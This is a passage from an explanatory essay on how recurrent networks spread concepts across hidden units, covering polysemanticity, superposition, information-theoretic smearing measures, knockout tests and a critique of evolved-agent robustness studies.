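# Why Recurrent Networks Spread Concepts Across Hidden Units, and What This Does to Localisation

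## What it means for a concept to sit in a hidden unit

A recurrent neural network takes in a sequence one element at a time and carries a memory from each step to the next. Researchers have trained such networks to model speech and music, translate between languages and control simulated agents. The memory, called the hidden state, is a list of numbers, each of which is the activation of one hidden unit.

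People who want to understand how a trained network does its task often begin by looking for the unit that holds a given concept. A concept here is any variable in the task or the world that the network may have information about. In a network that catches falling blocks, the unit might be one for the size of the block, and in a network that reads sentences, one for whether the subject is singular or plural. Such a unit sometimes exists, but quite often one unit varies with several unrelated concepts, and information about one concept is spread across many units. Localisation, the search for the part of a network that carries a concept, therefore takes more care than looking for a single unit.

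### The recurrent update

In the simplest recurrent network, the hidden state at time t follows from the state one step earlier and from the current input:

hₜ = f(Wₕhₜ₋₁ + Wₓxₜ)

Here xₜ is the input vector and hₜ is the hidden state, with one coordinate per unit. Training adjusts the weight matrices Wₕ and Wₓ. The function f, usually the hyperbolic tangent (tanh) or a similar S-shaped curve, squashes each coordinate separately. A further set of weights computes the output from hₜ. Anything from the past that the network will need later has to pass through the hidden state.

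Chung, Gulcehre and colleagues (2014) point out in *Empirical Evaluation of Gated Recurrent Neural Networks on Sequence Modeling* that this plain network replaces the content of every unit at every step. Two gated designs were meant to make it easier to keep old content. The long short-term memory (LSTM) gives each unit a separate memory cell and three gates. The gates are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the cell's old content stays, how much new content enters and how much of the cell's content the rest of the network receives. The gated recurrent unit (GRU) has no separate cell. Its update gate mixes each unit's old value with a candidate new value, and its reset gate sets how much of the old state goes into that candidate.

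### Measuring information in bits

To say how much a unit "carries" about a concept one needs a measure, and the usual one is mutual information. It starts from entropy, the uncertainty about a variable X before anyone has looked at anything: H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x). A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information between X and a unit U is the amount by which knowing the unit's value reduces that uncertainty on average:

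I(X; U) = H(X) − H(X | U)

If a block is equally likely to be small or large, a unit that is on for large blocks and off for small ones carries 1 bit about size, and a unit that varies independently of size carries 0 bits. A unit that is on for every large block and half of the small ones falls in between. It is off a quarter of the time, and the block is then certainly small. When it is on, the block is large with probability 2/3, which leaves 0.92 bit of uncertainty about size. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.92 = 0.69 bit, so the unit carries 1 − 0.69 = 0.31 bit.

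Mutual information captures any dependence between a hidden unit and a concept, linear or not, but it also counts information that the rest of the network may be unable to extract.

### Kinds of code

In a localist code, each unit responds to only one concept, a rule the cognitive scientist Jeffrey Elman gave as "one node/one concept". In *Distributed Representations, Simple Recurrent Networks, and Grammatical Structure*, Elman (1991) argued against using this code for language. A network has a fixed number of units, but a sentence with several clauses can have several subjects and agents, and nobody knows in advance how many units to set aside for each role. The alternative is a distributed code, in which a concept corresponds to a pattern across many units.

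"Polysemantic" describes a single unit: it responds to several unrelated concepts, whatever the cause. Smearing describes the whole hidden state, and it is something one measures, in bits: several concepts in one unit, and one concept over several units. (Work on evolved agents supplied the measure.)

Superposition is a narrower notion, in which a network represents more features than its activation space has dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats features, the properties a network represents, as directions in that space. If feature i has the value xᵢ and the direction Wᵢ, the hidden state is the sum of the terms xᵢWᵢ. Only n directions in an n-dimensional space can be at right angles to one another, so a network with more than n features must use overlapping directions, and one active feature then looks like slight activity in others. In the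 paper's matrix form, where the directions are the columns of W, superposition means that WᵀW has no inverse. The strict definition matters because physicists use the same word for any mixture of basic states, with no requirement that features outnumber dimensions.

### Elman's networks

Distributed codes entered the study of recurrent networks early. Elman used a simple recurrent network, which copies its hidden units' activations into context units that feed back into the hidden units with the next input. This is equivalent to the plain recurrent update. In the 1991 experiment, the network had 70 hidden units and learned to predict the next word in sentences from a small artificial grammar with 8 nouns, 12 verbs, the word "who" and a full stop. Each input word was a vector with a single 1, so nothing in the input marked a word as a noun or as plural. The network had to learn from word order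 alone that "boys" takes "chase" and "boy" takes "chases", even with a relative clause in between.

The network learned this rather well. On new sentences, its predictions had an average cosine of 0.852 with the true probabilities of the next word, where 1 would mean the same proportions. To find out how the hidden state encoded the grammar, Elman used principal component analysis rather than examining each unit separately. This method rotates the axes of the space to point along the directions in which the states vary most. He wrote that there is no guarantee that the dimensions of interest will line up with the hidden units, and he took this to be what "distributed" means.

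The second of these new axes tracked the number of the main subject. Elman compared "boy who boys chase chases boy" with "boys who boys chase chase boy". The hidden states for the two sentences stayed apart along this axis throughout the relative clause and came together at the main verb, after which the subject's number no longer matters for prediction. Other axes separated nouns from verbs, or verbs that need an object from verbs that cannot take one. So the location of the subject's number in this network was a direction across the hidden units. Elman found it by inspecting one network, and he acknowledged that a linear method can give an incomplete picture of a nonlinear computation.

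Spare units can make a network's hidden state harder to read, which counts against the idea that networks spread concepts out because they are short of units. In *Graded State Machines*, Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland (1991) trained Elman's architecture on strings of letters from a finite-state grammar, a small diagram of nodes in which each arrow from one node to the next produces a letter. With only 3 hidden units, the network accepted all of 20,000 grammatical test strings. Among 130,000 random strings, it accepted the 260 or so that were grammatical and rejected the rest. Its hidden states fell into groups that matched the nodes of the grammar. A network with 15 hidden units mastered the task with a third of the training, but most of that correspondence was gone because it had developed several redundant patterns for the same node. Servan-Schreiber and colleagues attributed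 the smaller network's closer match to its lack of spare units, since three units leave little room for anything except the current node. They studied patterns across units, not single units, so the experiment does not bear directly on polysemantic units.

### Two variables in two units

A small example shows how completely a code can mix its concepts when there is a unit for every one of them. A network has to remember two independent variables, a and b, each +1 or −1 with probability one half. It has two hidden units. The aligned code gives each variable a unit of its own, h₁ = a and h₂ = b. Suppose the network uses this code instead:

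h₁ = (a + b)/√2 and h₂ = (a − b)/√2

This is the aligned code with its axes turned through 45 degrees (and one of them flipped). No information goes missing, since a = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and b = (h₁ − h₂)/√2. The four possible states are:

| a | b | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | √2 | 0 |
| +1 | −1 | 0 | √2 |
| −1 | +1 | 0 | −√2 |
| −1 | −1 | −√2 | 0 |

Half the time, h₁ is √2 or −√2, which determines the value of a. Otherwise h₁ is 0, and a is equally likely to be +1 or −1, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. The average remaining uncertainty is 0.5 bit, so h₁ carries 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 bit about a. The same calculation gives 0.5 bit for h₁ and b, for h₂ and a, and for h₂ and b. Both units are therefore polysemantic, and each feature is smeared across them as evenly as possible. Yet there is no superposition, because the two features occupy two dimensions and their directions, (1, 1)/√2 for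 a and (1, −1)/√2 for b, are at right angles.

A knockout of h₁ sets it to zero and leaves the rest of the network unchanged. The network's estimate of a becomes h₂/√2, which is correct whenever h₂ is not zero. When h₂ is zero, the estimate is a tie and the answer is a random guess. Each case occurs half the time, and half the guesses are right, so recall of a falls to 75%. The same is true of b. In the aligned code, knocking out h₁ reduces recall of a to 50%, which is chance, and leaves recall of b at 100%.

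Recall averaged over the two variables is 75% in both networks, so an experimenter who recorded only the average could not tell the two codes apart. Recording the variables separately would reveal a specialised unit in one network and a general-purpose unit in the other. Localisation is still possible in the rotated code. If the experimenter removes the hidden state's component along (1, 1)/√2 instead of a whole unit, recall of a drops to chance and recall of b is unaffected.

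The result also depends on which concepts are tested. In the rotated code, h₁ is zero exactly when a and b differ, and h₂ is zero exactly when they agree, so each unit carries a full bit about whether a and b are equal. Somebody who tested for equality, but not for a or b, would report two units that both track it perfectly.

### Polysemantic units without superposition

The rotated code shows that units can be polysemantic without superposition. The AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan wrote *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* because he kept meeting colleagues who treated the two as the same thing. Superposition is one explanation for polysemantic units. If a network represents more features than it has units, some units must respond to more than one feature, but finding such units doesn't imply that the network represents more features than it has units.

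Chan describes three ways a network could have polysemantic units without superposition. The features may lie at right angles to each other but not along the units, as in the rotated code. They may not correspond to directions at all. Or the network might store its data in something like a lookup table, with no meaningful features. He considers this last case conceptually open, though the constructions in the literature require weights so extreme that training probably never produces them.

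The case of features at right angles is the most relevant here, and Chan gives several reasons why training might produce it. Training may stop at a solution that is good but not the tidiest. In his own small experiments, networks wide enough to solve their task perfectly still tended to learn solutions with polysemantic units. Features that usually occur together may share a unit because separating them has little benefit. Sometimes a mixture is useful for the computation itself. For example, a network with one hidden layer can multiply two numbers x and y using the identity xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, with some units responding to the sum and others to the difference. An observer who varies x and y one at a time will find units that respond to both. One could object that x + y and x − y are the network's real features and that the observer is looking for the wrong ones. Chan has some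 sympathy with this objection, which applies equally to the rotated code.

Chan concedes that he has no concrete demonstration of polysemantic units without superposition in a real model. He thinks superposition probably accounts for a substantial share of the polysemantic units that people observe, especially in language models, where the concepts that share a unit are often unrelated. But he shows that a polysemantic unit is not by itself evidence of superposition. Identifying superposition also requires counting the features and comparing their number with the number of dimensions.

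### Why single units might be special

Whether a network has any tendency to use the aligned code depends on the function f. Suppose first that the network is linear, so that f leaves its input unchanged. Take any invertible matrix M, and let g = Mh be the hidden state in new coordinates. Then

gₜ = (M Wₕ M⁻¹) gₜ₋₁ + (M Wₓ) xₜ

and if the old network computed its output as C h, the new one computes C M⁻¹ g, which is the same number. The weights have absorbed the change of coordinates, and the two networks behave identically on every input. Training on the task alone therefore has nothing to choose between them by. Even the common penalty on the sum of squared weights does not help, because for a pure rotation that sum stays the same. Elhage and colleagues describe such a space as having no privileged basis. In such a space the single units are no more significant than any other set of axes,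 and it makes little sense to ask what one of them stands for.

Applying tanh to each coordinate separately removes most of this freedom. The weights can now compensate for turning the axes only if turning and then applying tanh gives the same result as applying tanh and then turning. The results differ for the point (1, 1) and the 45-degree turn from the example. Applying tanh first gives (0.76, 0.76), and turning this gives (1.08, 0). Turning first gives (1.41, 0), and applying tanh to this gives (0.89, 0).

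Albertini and Sontag proved a general version for recurrent networks in *Identifiability of Discrete-Time Neural Networks*. If f is an odd function such as tanh, and mild conditions rule out degenerate cases such as two units with identical input weights, then the network's input-output behaviour determines its weights except for the order of the units and the sign of each one. A network with n units therefore has 2ⁿn! equivalent sets of weights, or 8 for two units, whereas a linear network has infinitely many. Their proof assumes that the hidden state starts at zero, and they extended the result to arbitrary starting states in *Uniqueness of Weights for Recurrent Nets*.

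This theorem rules out rotating a given network's hidden state without changing what the network computes, but it does not say that training will put one concept in each unit. A tanh network can easily form the rotated code. Let h₁ = tanh(w(a + b)) and h₂ = tanh(w(a − b)) for some positive weight w. Each unit then takes one of three values, −s, 0 or s, and the output weights recover a exactly as (h₁ + h₂)/s and b as (h₁ − h₂)/s.

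The rotated code is harder to hold over time. A tanh unit can keep the value s from one step to the next without further input only if its connection to itself has a weight greater than 1, because tanh shrinks positive numbers. But with such a weight the value 0 is unstable, so a small disturbance grows at every step until the unit has drifted towards s or −s. In every state of the rotated code, one of the two units is at 0. Connections between the units cannot fix this, since any such connection would push that unit away from 0. The aligned code keeps both units at s or −s, where small disturbances die out. In this tiny network, the shape of tanh therefore gives the aligned code an advantage, but only when the network has to hold the memory as a fixed state and there is some noise.

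Gates also favour the aligned code. In the equations of Chung and colleagues, each unit has its own gate values, and a gate multiplies its unit's content by a single number. An LSTM that uses the aligned code can therefore forget a and keep b by closing one forget gate. No setting of the two forget gates does this in the rotated code, because erasing a would require replacing h₁ with (h₁ − h₂)/2, and the forget gates cannot mix units. The network could still forget a and keep b by computing new content through its ordinary weights, so gates, too, encourage the aligned code without requiring it.

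A basis is privileged when something in the architecture makes the individual units special, giving features a reason to line up with them, though they may not do so. According to Elhage and colleagues, a privileged basis encourages features to align with units, while superposition works against that alignment. A review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), adds that without a privileged basis, polysemantic units should be expected even when there are exactly as many features as units. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) says activations tend to cluster along the unit axes because functions like tanh are applied one coordinate at a time.

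*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) found that randomly rotating a trained network's internal representations raised its error about as much as leaving the layers up to that point untrained, so the particular axes clearly mattered. But the units of two separately trained networks, allowing for a different order, matched less well than those of two random networks, except in the narrowest networks. If every network settled on the same natural list of concepts, with one unit for each, the trained pair should have matched better. Trained networks therefore seem to depend on their particular units without all having the same ones.

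### Reading a unit and knocking it out

There are two common ways to test whether a concept sits in a unit. One is to record the unit's activation over many inputs and measure how well it predicts the concept, for instance by computing the mutual information between the two. The other is to fix the activation at some value, usually zero, and see which abilities get worse. Both tests give the same answer in the two-variable example, but they measure different things and can easily give different results.

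Hidden states can carry information that the network does not need. In the three-unit network of Servan-Schreiber and colleagues, the hidden states for a given node also differed slightly depending on the path the string took to reach it. The path does not affect which letters may come next, so the network did not need to record it, but an experimenter could still read it from the hidden states. The network can also do without one copy of information that is stored twice. If two units both hold a, and the network uses the sign of their sum, each unit carries a full bit about a, and the network can lose either one without making errors.

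A reading can also reveal information in a form that the network cannot use. In the rotated code, h₁ alone is enough to tell whether a and b are equal, but an output unit that applies a single threshold to h₁ cannot separate the two cases, because the value for "different" lies between the two values for "equal".

Knockouts mislead in the opposite way. Suppose one unit holds a, and another is always 1 and supplies the threshold against which the network compares the first. The constant unit carries no information about a or anything else, but setting it to zero may still badly impair the recall of a. An experimenter who relied on the knockout alone would then conclude that the constant unit stored the memory.

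The value at which the experimenter fixes the unit also matters. In the rotated code, h₁ is normally zero when a and b differ. If a and b are equal, h₂ is zero, so fixing h₁ at zero puts the network in the state (0, 0), which never occurs in normal operation. A simple readout then produces a tie, and the answer is a guess. A larger network goes on computing from that state for many more steps, and its later errors may be due as much to the abnormal state as to the loss of a and b.

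## Smeared concepts in evolved block-catching agents

The measure of smearing in bits comes from an experiment with simulated agents that catch falling blocks. Hintze, Kirkpatrick and Adami (2018), in *The structure of evolved representations across different substrates for artificial intelligence*, evolved three kinds of controller for such an agent, one of them a plain recurrent network, and measured how much information each hidden unit held about the block. In the recurrent networks, each concept tended to be spread across the hidden state. These networks also performed worst with faulty sensors. Hintze and colleagues concluded that smearing makes a network fragile, but their evidence for this is much weaker than their evidence for the smearing itself.

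### Catching small blocks and avoiding large ones

The agent sits at the bottom of a grid 16 columns wide and 32 rows high, whose left and right edges join. Blocks fall from the top one at a time, and each block also moves one column sideways at every step, always in the same direction. The agent can move left or right. It should catch blocks two columns wide and avoid blocks four columns wide. Every agent faces all 64 combinations of two block sizes, two directions and 16 starting positions.

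The agent is six columns wide and has four upward-pointing sensors, two at each end, which leaves a two-column blind spot in the middle. A small block above the left pair switches on both sensors, and so does a large block that also covers the blind spot. A small block directly above the blind spot switches on nothing, just as if there were no block. In *The Evolution of Representation in Simple Cognitive Networks*, Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2013) used an earlier version of the task on a 20 by 20 grid. They count eight possible sensor patterns, only three of which are enough to determine the block's size. To work out the block's direction, the agent has to compare sensor readings from at least two moments. Marstaller and colleagues report, without showing the data, that no agent can solve the task without memory.

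### Three kinds of controller

The first kind of controller is the plain recurrent network from the previous section. It has four sensor inputs and ten hidden units. Each input and hidden unit feeds through a tanh into all ten hidden units and two motor outputs at the next step. The second kind is an LSTM with a hidden state of comparable size.

The third kind is a Markov Brain, a network of logic gates that also has ten hidden units. Each gate reads between one and four of the sensors, hidden units and outputs, looks up the combination in a table, and writes the result to between one and four places. Hintze, Edlund and colleagues (2017), in *Markov Brains*, give the example of a gate with two inputs and two outputs. The first output is on if both inputs are on, and the second is on if exactly one input is on. In newer versions the units can hold any number, but logic gates like this one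 treat every value above 0 as "on" and everything else as "off". All the gates work at the same time. A unit returns to 0 unless a gate writes to it, so a Markov Brain can remember something only by rewriting it at every step.

The important difference between the three kinds of controller is what evolution can change. In all three, a genome (a long list of numbers) specifies the controller, and random mutations alter the genome. For the recurrent network and the LSTM, the genome sets only the weights, and the wiring stays the same. For a Markov Brain, the genome sets how many gates there are, what each one computes, and which units it reads from and writes to.

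For each kind of agent, Hintze and colleagues evolved 400 separate populations of 100 agents over 10,000 generations. An agent's score was multiplied by 1.05 for every correct decision and divided by 1.05 for every mistake, so a perfect agent scored about 10% more than one with a single mistake. Perfect agents emerged in 154 of the Markov Brain runs, 130 of the recurrent network runs and 64 of the LSTM runs. Except in one plot, they measured smearing only in these perfect agents, so the differences they found between the three kinds cannot simply reflect differences in skill.

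The researchers used evolution instead of gradient descent, the usual way to train a network, because they had no gradient method for Markov Brains and did not see how to apply one to a task where the correct move at each step is unknown. They acknowledge that networks trained by gradient descent might organise their information differently, a question that later experiments took up.

### Information beyond the sensors

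A hidden unit that repeats the current reading of a sensor carries information about the block, but it doesn't remember anything. Marstaller and colleagues compare this to a digital camera, whose chip mirrors the scene in front of it. They wanted a measure that leaves such copies out, and they defined the representation R as the information that the hidden state has about the world beyond what the sensors already show:

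R = H(W:B|S) = H(W:B) − I(W:B:S)

Here W is the state of the world, B is the hidden state (B for "brain") and S is the state of the sensors. H(W:B) is the mutual information between the world and the hidden state, and I(W:B:S) is the part of that information they share with the sensors. R also equals H(W|S) − H(W|B,S), which is how much uncertainty about the world falls when someone who already sees the sensors also sees the hidden state.

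The term I(W:B:S) can be negative. Suppose the block's direction and a sensor reading are independent coin tosses with values 0 or 1, and a unit is on when exactly one of them is 1. The unit alone carries no information about the direction, so H(W:B) is 0 bits. But anyone who sees both the unit and the sensor can work out the direction, so R is 1 bit and I(W:B:S) is −1 bit. According to Hintze and colleagues, the term is negative most of the time. R therefore includes some information that nobody could read from the unit alone.

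Experimenters also have to reduce the world to a few concepts. Hintze and colleagues used three: whether the block is small or large, whether it is left or right of the agent, and whether it is moving left or right. Marstaller and colleagues had a fourth, whether any sensor was on, and they admit that such a list reflects what the experimenters consider important.

This choice affects how smeared a unit looks. For example, a unit might be on only when the block is to the left and moving right. If location and direction are independent, the unit is on a quarter of the time. Leaving the sensors aside, it carries 0.31 bit about each. It would count as smeared even though it perfectly detects a block approaching from the left, which is quite useful for catching blocks.

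### Two sums for smearing

Hintze and colleagues calculated R for each pair of concept and unit to see how the information is distributed. The results form a matrix M with a row for each of the three concepts and a column for each of the ten units. They expected that a person designing a controller by hand would give each concept its own unit, which would leave most of the matrix empty.

They defined the overlap between two concepts in a unit as the smaller of the two entries. In their example, a unit holds 0.2 bit about the direction, 0.5 bit about the location and 0.3 bit about the size. The overlap is 0.2 for direction and location, 0.2 for direction and size, and 0.3 for location and size, so the unit's smearing is their sum, 0.7. The largest entry never counts because it is never the smaller of a pair. A unit that holds a full bit about the size and nothing else therefore has a smearing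 of 0.

Adding these scores over all units gives the within-unit sum, which measures how far units hold several concepts at once:

within-unit sum = Σ over units u, Σ over pairs of concepts c, d of min(M_cu, M_du)

The across-unit sum does the same in the other direction. It takes each concept in turn and adds up the overlaps between pairs of units:

across-unit sum = Σ over concepts c, Σ over pairs of units u, v of min(M_cu, M_cv)

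Plain names for the two quantities avoid confusion, because Hintze and colleagues call them S_N and S_C but swap these names between their text and their equations.

The two-variable network from the previous section, which has no sensors to take into account, shows how the sums behave.

| Code | Within-unit sum | Across-unit sum |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned: one unit for a, one for b | 0 | 0 |
| Rotated: each unit has 0.5 bit about a and 0.5 bit about b | 1 | 1 |
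| Packed: one unit equals 2a + b, the other is idle | 1 | 0 |
| Copied: both units hold a, and b is lost | 0 | 1 |

Neither sum alone distinguishes all four codes. The within-unit sum is the same for the packed and rotated codes, and the across-unit sum is the same for the copied and rotated codes, even though each unit of the copied code holds only one concept.

Neither sum corrects for the total amount of information. If every entry in one agent's matrix is twice as large as in another's, both sums are also twice as large, even though the agents spread their information in the same proportions.

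### How continuous units become countable

Calculating R requires probabilities, which the experimenters estimate by counting how often each state occurs. This is easy for a Markov Brain, whose units are either on or off. The units of the recurrent network and the LSTM take continuous values, which the experimenters must first sort into classes. Hintze and colleagues do not give their rule for this. Marstaller and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2018 study, turned negative values into 0 and positive values into 1, so the later study probably did the same.

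Marstaller and colleagues argue that this cut does not bias R. Sorting a continuous variable into small intervals changes its entropy by a correction term, and these terms cancel in the formula for R. But as they note, the cancellation is exact only in the limit of ever smaller intervals, and a single cut at zero is about as far from that limit as possible.

The codes in the table show how much smearing the cut can hide. In the packed code, 2a + b always has the same sign as a, so after the cut the unit still has 1 bit about a but 0 bits about b, and its smearing disappears. In the rotated code, the cut reduces each unit's information about each variable from 0.5 to 0.31 bit, so both sums fall from 1 to 0.62. The aligned code still scores 0.

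Reducing each unit's value to its sign can lower the entries of the matrix but never raise them, because the sign cannot carry more information than the value that determines it. If Hintze and colleagues used this cut at zero, the recurrent networks are at least as smeared as they reported, and the contrast with the Markov Brains still holds. The position of the LSTMs is less certain, because a memory cell that always stays positive looks constant after the cut, whatever information it holds.

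Leaving the values as they are would have had the opposite effect. A full test consists of 64 blocks and 32 steps, or 2,048 moments, and a continuous unit could have a different value at nearly every one. Counting those values would make each unit appear to determine every concept completely. The ranking of the controllers would then depend a good deal on the method of counting.

### What evolved

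The recurrent networks were the most smeared by both sums, followed by the LSTMs and then the Markov Brains.

The three kinds of agent also developed differently over the generations. In the Markov Brains, certain units came to represent the block's direction early and continued to do so. In the recurrent networks, nearly all units carried information about the direction throughout, though a few occasionally carried more than the rest. In the LSTMs, a few units represented concepts clearly while others carried some information about every concept, and the strength of each concept in each unit kept changing.

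Hintze and colleagues attribute these differences to the wiring. In a recurrent network or LSTM, almost everything feeds into everything else, so a mutation to one weight can affect the whole network. A mutation to a gate in a Markov Brain affects only the units the gate writes to and whatever depends on them. This explanation seems plausible, and it means the smearing need not serve any purpose.

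Marstaller and colleagues found that R stayed roughly constant in networks with fixed wiring, even while their performance improved. Hintze and colleagues suggest that a recurrent network has some information about its environment from the start, because of how it is built, and only has to evolve a way to use it. If so, part of what the matrix records could be traces of recent sensor readings that reach every unit and that the agent mostly ignores. Knocking out single units would help test this, but Hintze and colleagues report no such knockouts. Marstaller and colleagues describe a method for Markov Brains that forces a unit to 0 and then to 1. If neither affects the agent's performance, the unit is inert.

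Even the Markov Brains were not localist. Marstaller and colleagues examined one that played perfectly and found that some of its units mainly carried a single concept, while others carried several. Most concepts were spread over more than one unit. Anyone looking for the unit for block size would have had fewer candidates to check in a Markov Brain than in a recurrent network, but still more than one.

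### Does smearing make an agent fragile?

Hintze and colleagues tested robustness by giving each sensor, at every step, a certain probability of returning a random 0 or 1 instead of the true reading. The random value is correct half the time, so a probability of 10% means that one reading in 20 is wrong. They tested each agent 20 times at each noise level. The Markov Brains, which smeared concepts the least, held up best, followed by the LSTMs and then the recurrent networks, which smeared them the most.

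Hintze and colleagues took this as evidence that smeared representations make agents vulnerable to noise. They had expected this link because other researchers had speculated that smeared representations make image classifiers easy to fool. They also plotted smearing against robustness and drew a downward-sloping straight line.

But Hintze and colleagues fitted this line to three points, the averages of the three kinds of controller. Even if smearing and robustness were unrelated, the three averages would rank in exactly opposite order one time in six. A correlation among agents of the same kind would be much more convincing, but they do not report one. Their plot also includes agents that never learned to play perfectly, so some of the low scores under noise may come from agents that already played poorly without it.

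The bigger problem is that the three kinds differ in other ways that could explain the result, most obviously in their wiring. In the recurrent network, a wrong sensor reading enters all ten hidden units and both motor outputs at the next step. In a Markov Brain, it enters only the gates that read that sensor, and it may not change their output. For example, if a gate requires two inputs to be on and one is off, the other makes no difference. Sparse wiring could therefore keep concepts apart and also stop errors from spreading, without either effect causing the other.

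Another difference is that a binary unit is either right or wrong, whereas a tanh unit can be slightly off. If a gate's output is right, it contains no trace of the disturbance, but the recurrent network passes a tanh unit's small error to every other unit at the next step.

A controller with tanh units and evolved wiring could separate these two explanations. Marstaller and colleagues had already built one for the 2013 study. It did not do well at the task. None of its 200 runs produced a perfect player, compared with 18 of the 200 runs with Markov Brains, though its best agent got 77 of 80 decisions right. Running the noise test on such controllers would show whether sparse wiring alone is enough to protect an agent.

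Spreading a concept across units also does not necessarily make it fragile. If three units hold copies of the same concept, each wrong 10% of the time independently of the others, and the network goes with the majority, it is wrong only 2.8% of the time. The across-unit sum counts these copies as smearing, even though they make the memory more reliable. In the experiment, however, the noise was in the sensors. A wrong reading can corrupt all the copies at once, so this kind of smearing could not help.

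### Noise during evolution

All the agents in the 2018 study evolved with perfect sensors, which may explain much of their fragility. Yeo (2019), in *Short note on the behavior of recurrent neural network for noisy dynamical system*, trained LSTMs to predict a standard chaotic time series from data with different amounts of noise. Those trained without noise became extremely sensitive to small disturbances. Those trained with more noise relied less on their input and more on their internal dynamics. Disturbances in the data affected them less, though they took longer to settle. The architecture was the same in each case, so training conditions alone can produce differences in robustness.

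In *The role of ambient noise in the evolution of robust mental representations in cognitive systems*, Kirkpatrick and Hintze (2019) studied noise during evolution. They found that the two sums broadly correlate, a result Kirkpatrick (2021) mentions in his dissertation, *Optimizing for Mental Representations in the Evolution of Artificial Cognitive Systems*. The sums' agreement on the ranking in 2018 is therefore less impressive than it looks.

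For the dissertation, Kirkpatrick evolved Markov Brains on the same block-catching task and rewarded some of them for a high R as well as for playing well. He found that selecting for R did not make the agents more fragile, even though agents with more information in their hidden states can also have more smearing. Among agents evolved without noise, those selected for R did about as well with unreliable sensors as the others. When noise was present during evolution, the agents selected for R did better.

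Kirkpatrick also searched for the best amount of smearing with MAP-Elites, an evolutionary method that sorts agents into a grid, here by their R and their smearing, and keeps the best agent in each cell. On the block-catching task, average performance was highest in the cell with R between 0.8 and 1.0 bit and smearing between 3.6 and 4.5. On another task, in which the agent must remember a number and compare it with a later one, the best range for smearing was 2.7 to 3.6. On both tasks, agents with the same R but less smearing did worse on average. These scores measure task performance, not resistance to noise, but they count against the idea that a controller should keep its concepts as separate as possible.

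### Dropout and adversarial images

A later study, *Robustness of Sparsely Distributed Representations to Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Sardar, Khan and colleagues, 2023), removed some of the differences that confuse the comparison between the three controllers. It used gradient descent to train networks to recognise handwritten digits. All the networks in the main experiment had the same non-recurrent design, with a single hidden layer of 20 tanh units. Only the rate of dropout varied. Dropout switches off hidden units at random during training so that the network cannot rely too heavily on any of them. The study trained 100 networks at each rate, each until it reached 96% accuracy.

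The measure of information had to change because these networks have no memory. For each digit, Sardar and colleagues calculated how much information passes from the input to the output through a group of hidden units and not through the rest. They then removed units one at a time, always choosing the one whose removal reduced this information least, and credited each unit with the amount lost. They applied the 2018 smearing calculation to the resulting matrix of 10 digits by 20 units.

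The robustness test used adversarial images. The method calculates whether lightening or darkening each pixel would increase the network's error, then shifts every pixel slightly in the direction that increases it. This attack is much more targeted than random noise.

The less smeared networks were more robust. The correlation was highly significant, and this time neither the wiring nor the type of unit could explain it. But Sardar and colleagues pooled networks with all dropout rates. Dropout increased smearing over a wide range of rates. It improved robustness slightly at rates of about 0.035 to 0.05 and reduced it at higher rates. The dropout rate could therefore have produced at least part of the correlation. Comparing networks with the same dropout rate would be a better test.

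Sardar and colleagues also measured how much the digits shared weights. For each digit, they calculated how strongly the network's error curves as each weight changes, which indicates how much the weight matters for that digit. If the same weights matter for every digit, the ten sets of values correlate with one another. Networks with stronger correlations, and so more sharing of weights, tended to be more robust (r = 0.42), whereas networks that shared more hidden units between digits tended to be more fragile. The two kinds of sharing were almost unrelated (r = 0.08).

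Sardar and colleagues warn that the sums also depend on the size of the matrix, so it may be impossible to compare networks with different numbers of hidden units. This could affect the LSTMs in the 2018 study, because Hintze and colleagues say they set the number of hidden states to ten, which might mean ten memory cells and ten outputs, or ten in total. Kirkpatrick's dissertation counts cells and outputs together.

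### Sparse codes and sparse wiring

Other work supports a link between sparse codes and robustness, but "sparse" often means something different there. *How Can We Be So Dense?* (2019) studied networks in which only a few of many units are active at once. With enough units, each pattern takes up so little of the space of possible patterns that noise rarely turns it into another. These networks were more robust to noise in tests on handwritten digits, spoken commands and small photographs. A sparse code in this sense can still use several units for each concept and several concepts for each unit. The networks also had sparse wiring, so, as with the Markov Brains, the experiment doesn't cleanly separate the effect of the code from that of the connections.

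*Sparse connectivity enables efficient information processing in cortex-like artificial neural networks* (2025) comes closer to separating the effects of sparse wiring from those of separate concepts. It found that sparsely connected networks form representations that are both distributed and robust. If this also holds for small evolved controllers, the Markov Brains may have coped well with noise mainly because of their wiring rather than the separation of their concepts.

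## Information that only a group of units holds

Hintze and colleagues calculated smearing from a table with one entry for each combination of concept and hidden unit. But two units can hold a concept jointly, with no information about it in either unit alone. The table then has a zero for each unit, and the concept seems to be missing.

### Exclusive-or and copies

Suppose two hidden units, u₁ and u₂, are independent coin tosses with values 0 or 1, and the concept c is their exclusive-or, which is 1 when exactly one unit is on:

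| u₁ | u₂ | c |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Whether u₁ is on or off, c is equally likely to be 0 or 1. Each unit alone therefore carries 0 bits about c, while the pair carries 1 bit. Reading single units doesn't reveal the concept, but knocking one out does disrupt it. Fixing u₁ at 0 makes the network output the value of u₂, which matches c only half the time, so recall drops to chance. Knocking out u₂ has the same effect. An experimenter who tried only one of these knockouts could easily conclude that the concept was stored in that unit.

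Now suppose that both units are copies of c, and that the network answers 1 if at least one of them is on. Each unit carries 1 bit about c, and so does the pair. The network can lose either unit without making errors. Reading the units finds the concept in two places and knocking them out one at a time finds it in none, so neither test gives it a single location.

Even with both tests, a unit that carries 0 bits but whose knockout ruins recall might be half of an exclusive-or, or it might be a constant unit that supplies a threshold, like the one in the first section. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to read units together. Reading u₁ together with u₂ raises the total from 0 bits to 1, whereas reading a constant unit together with another unit adds no information.

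Whether a concept is hidden in this way also depends on the axes. In the aligned code from the first section, neither unit alone shows whether a and b are equal, but either unit of the rotated code does.

### Redundancy and synergy

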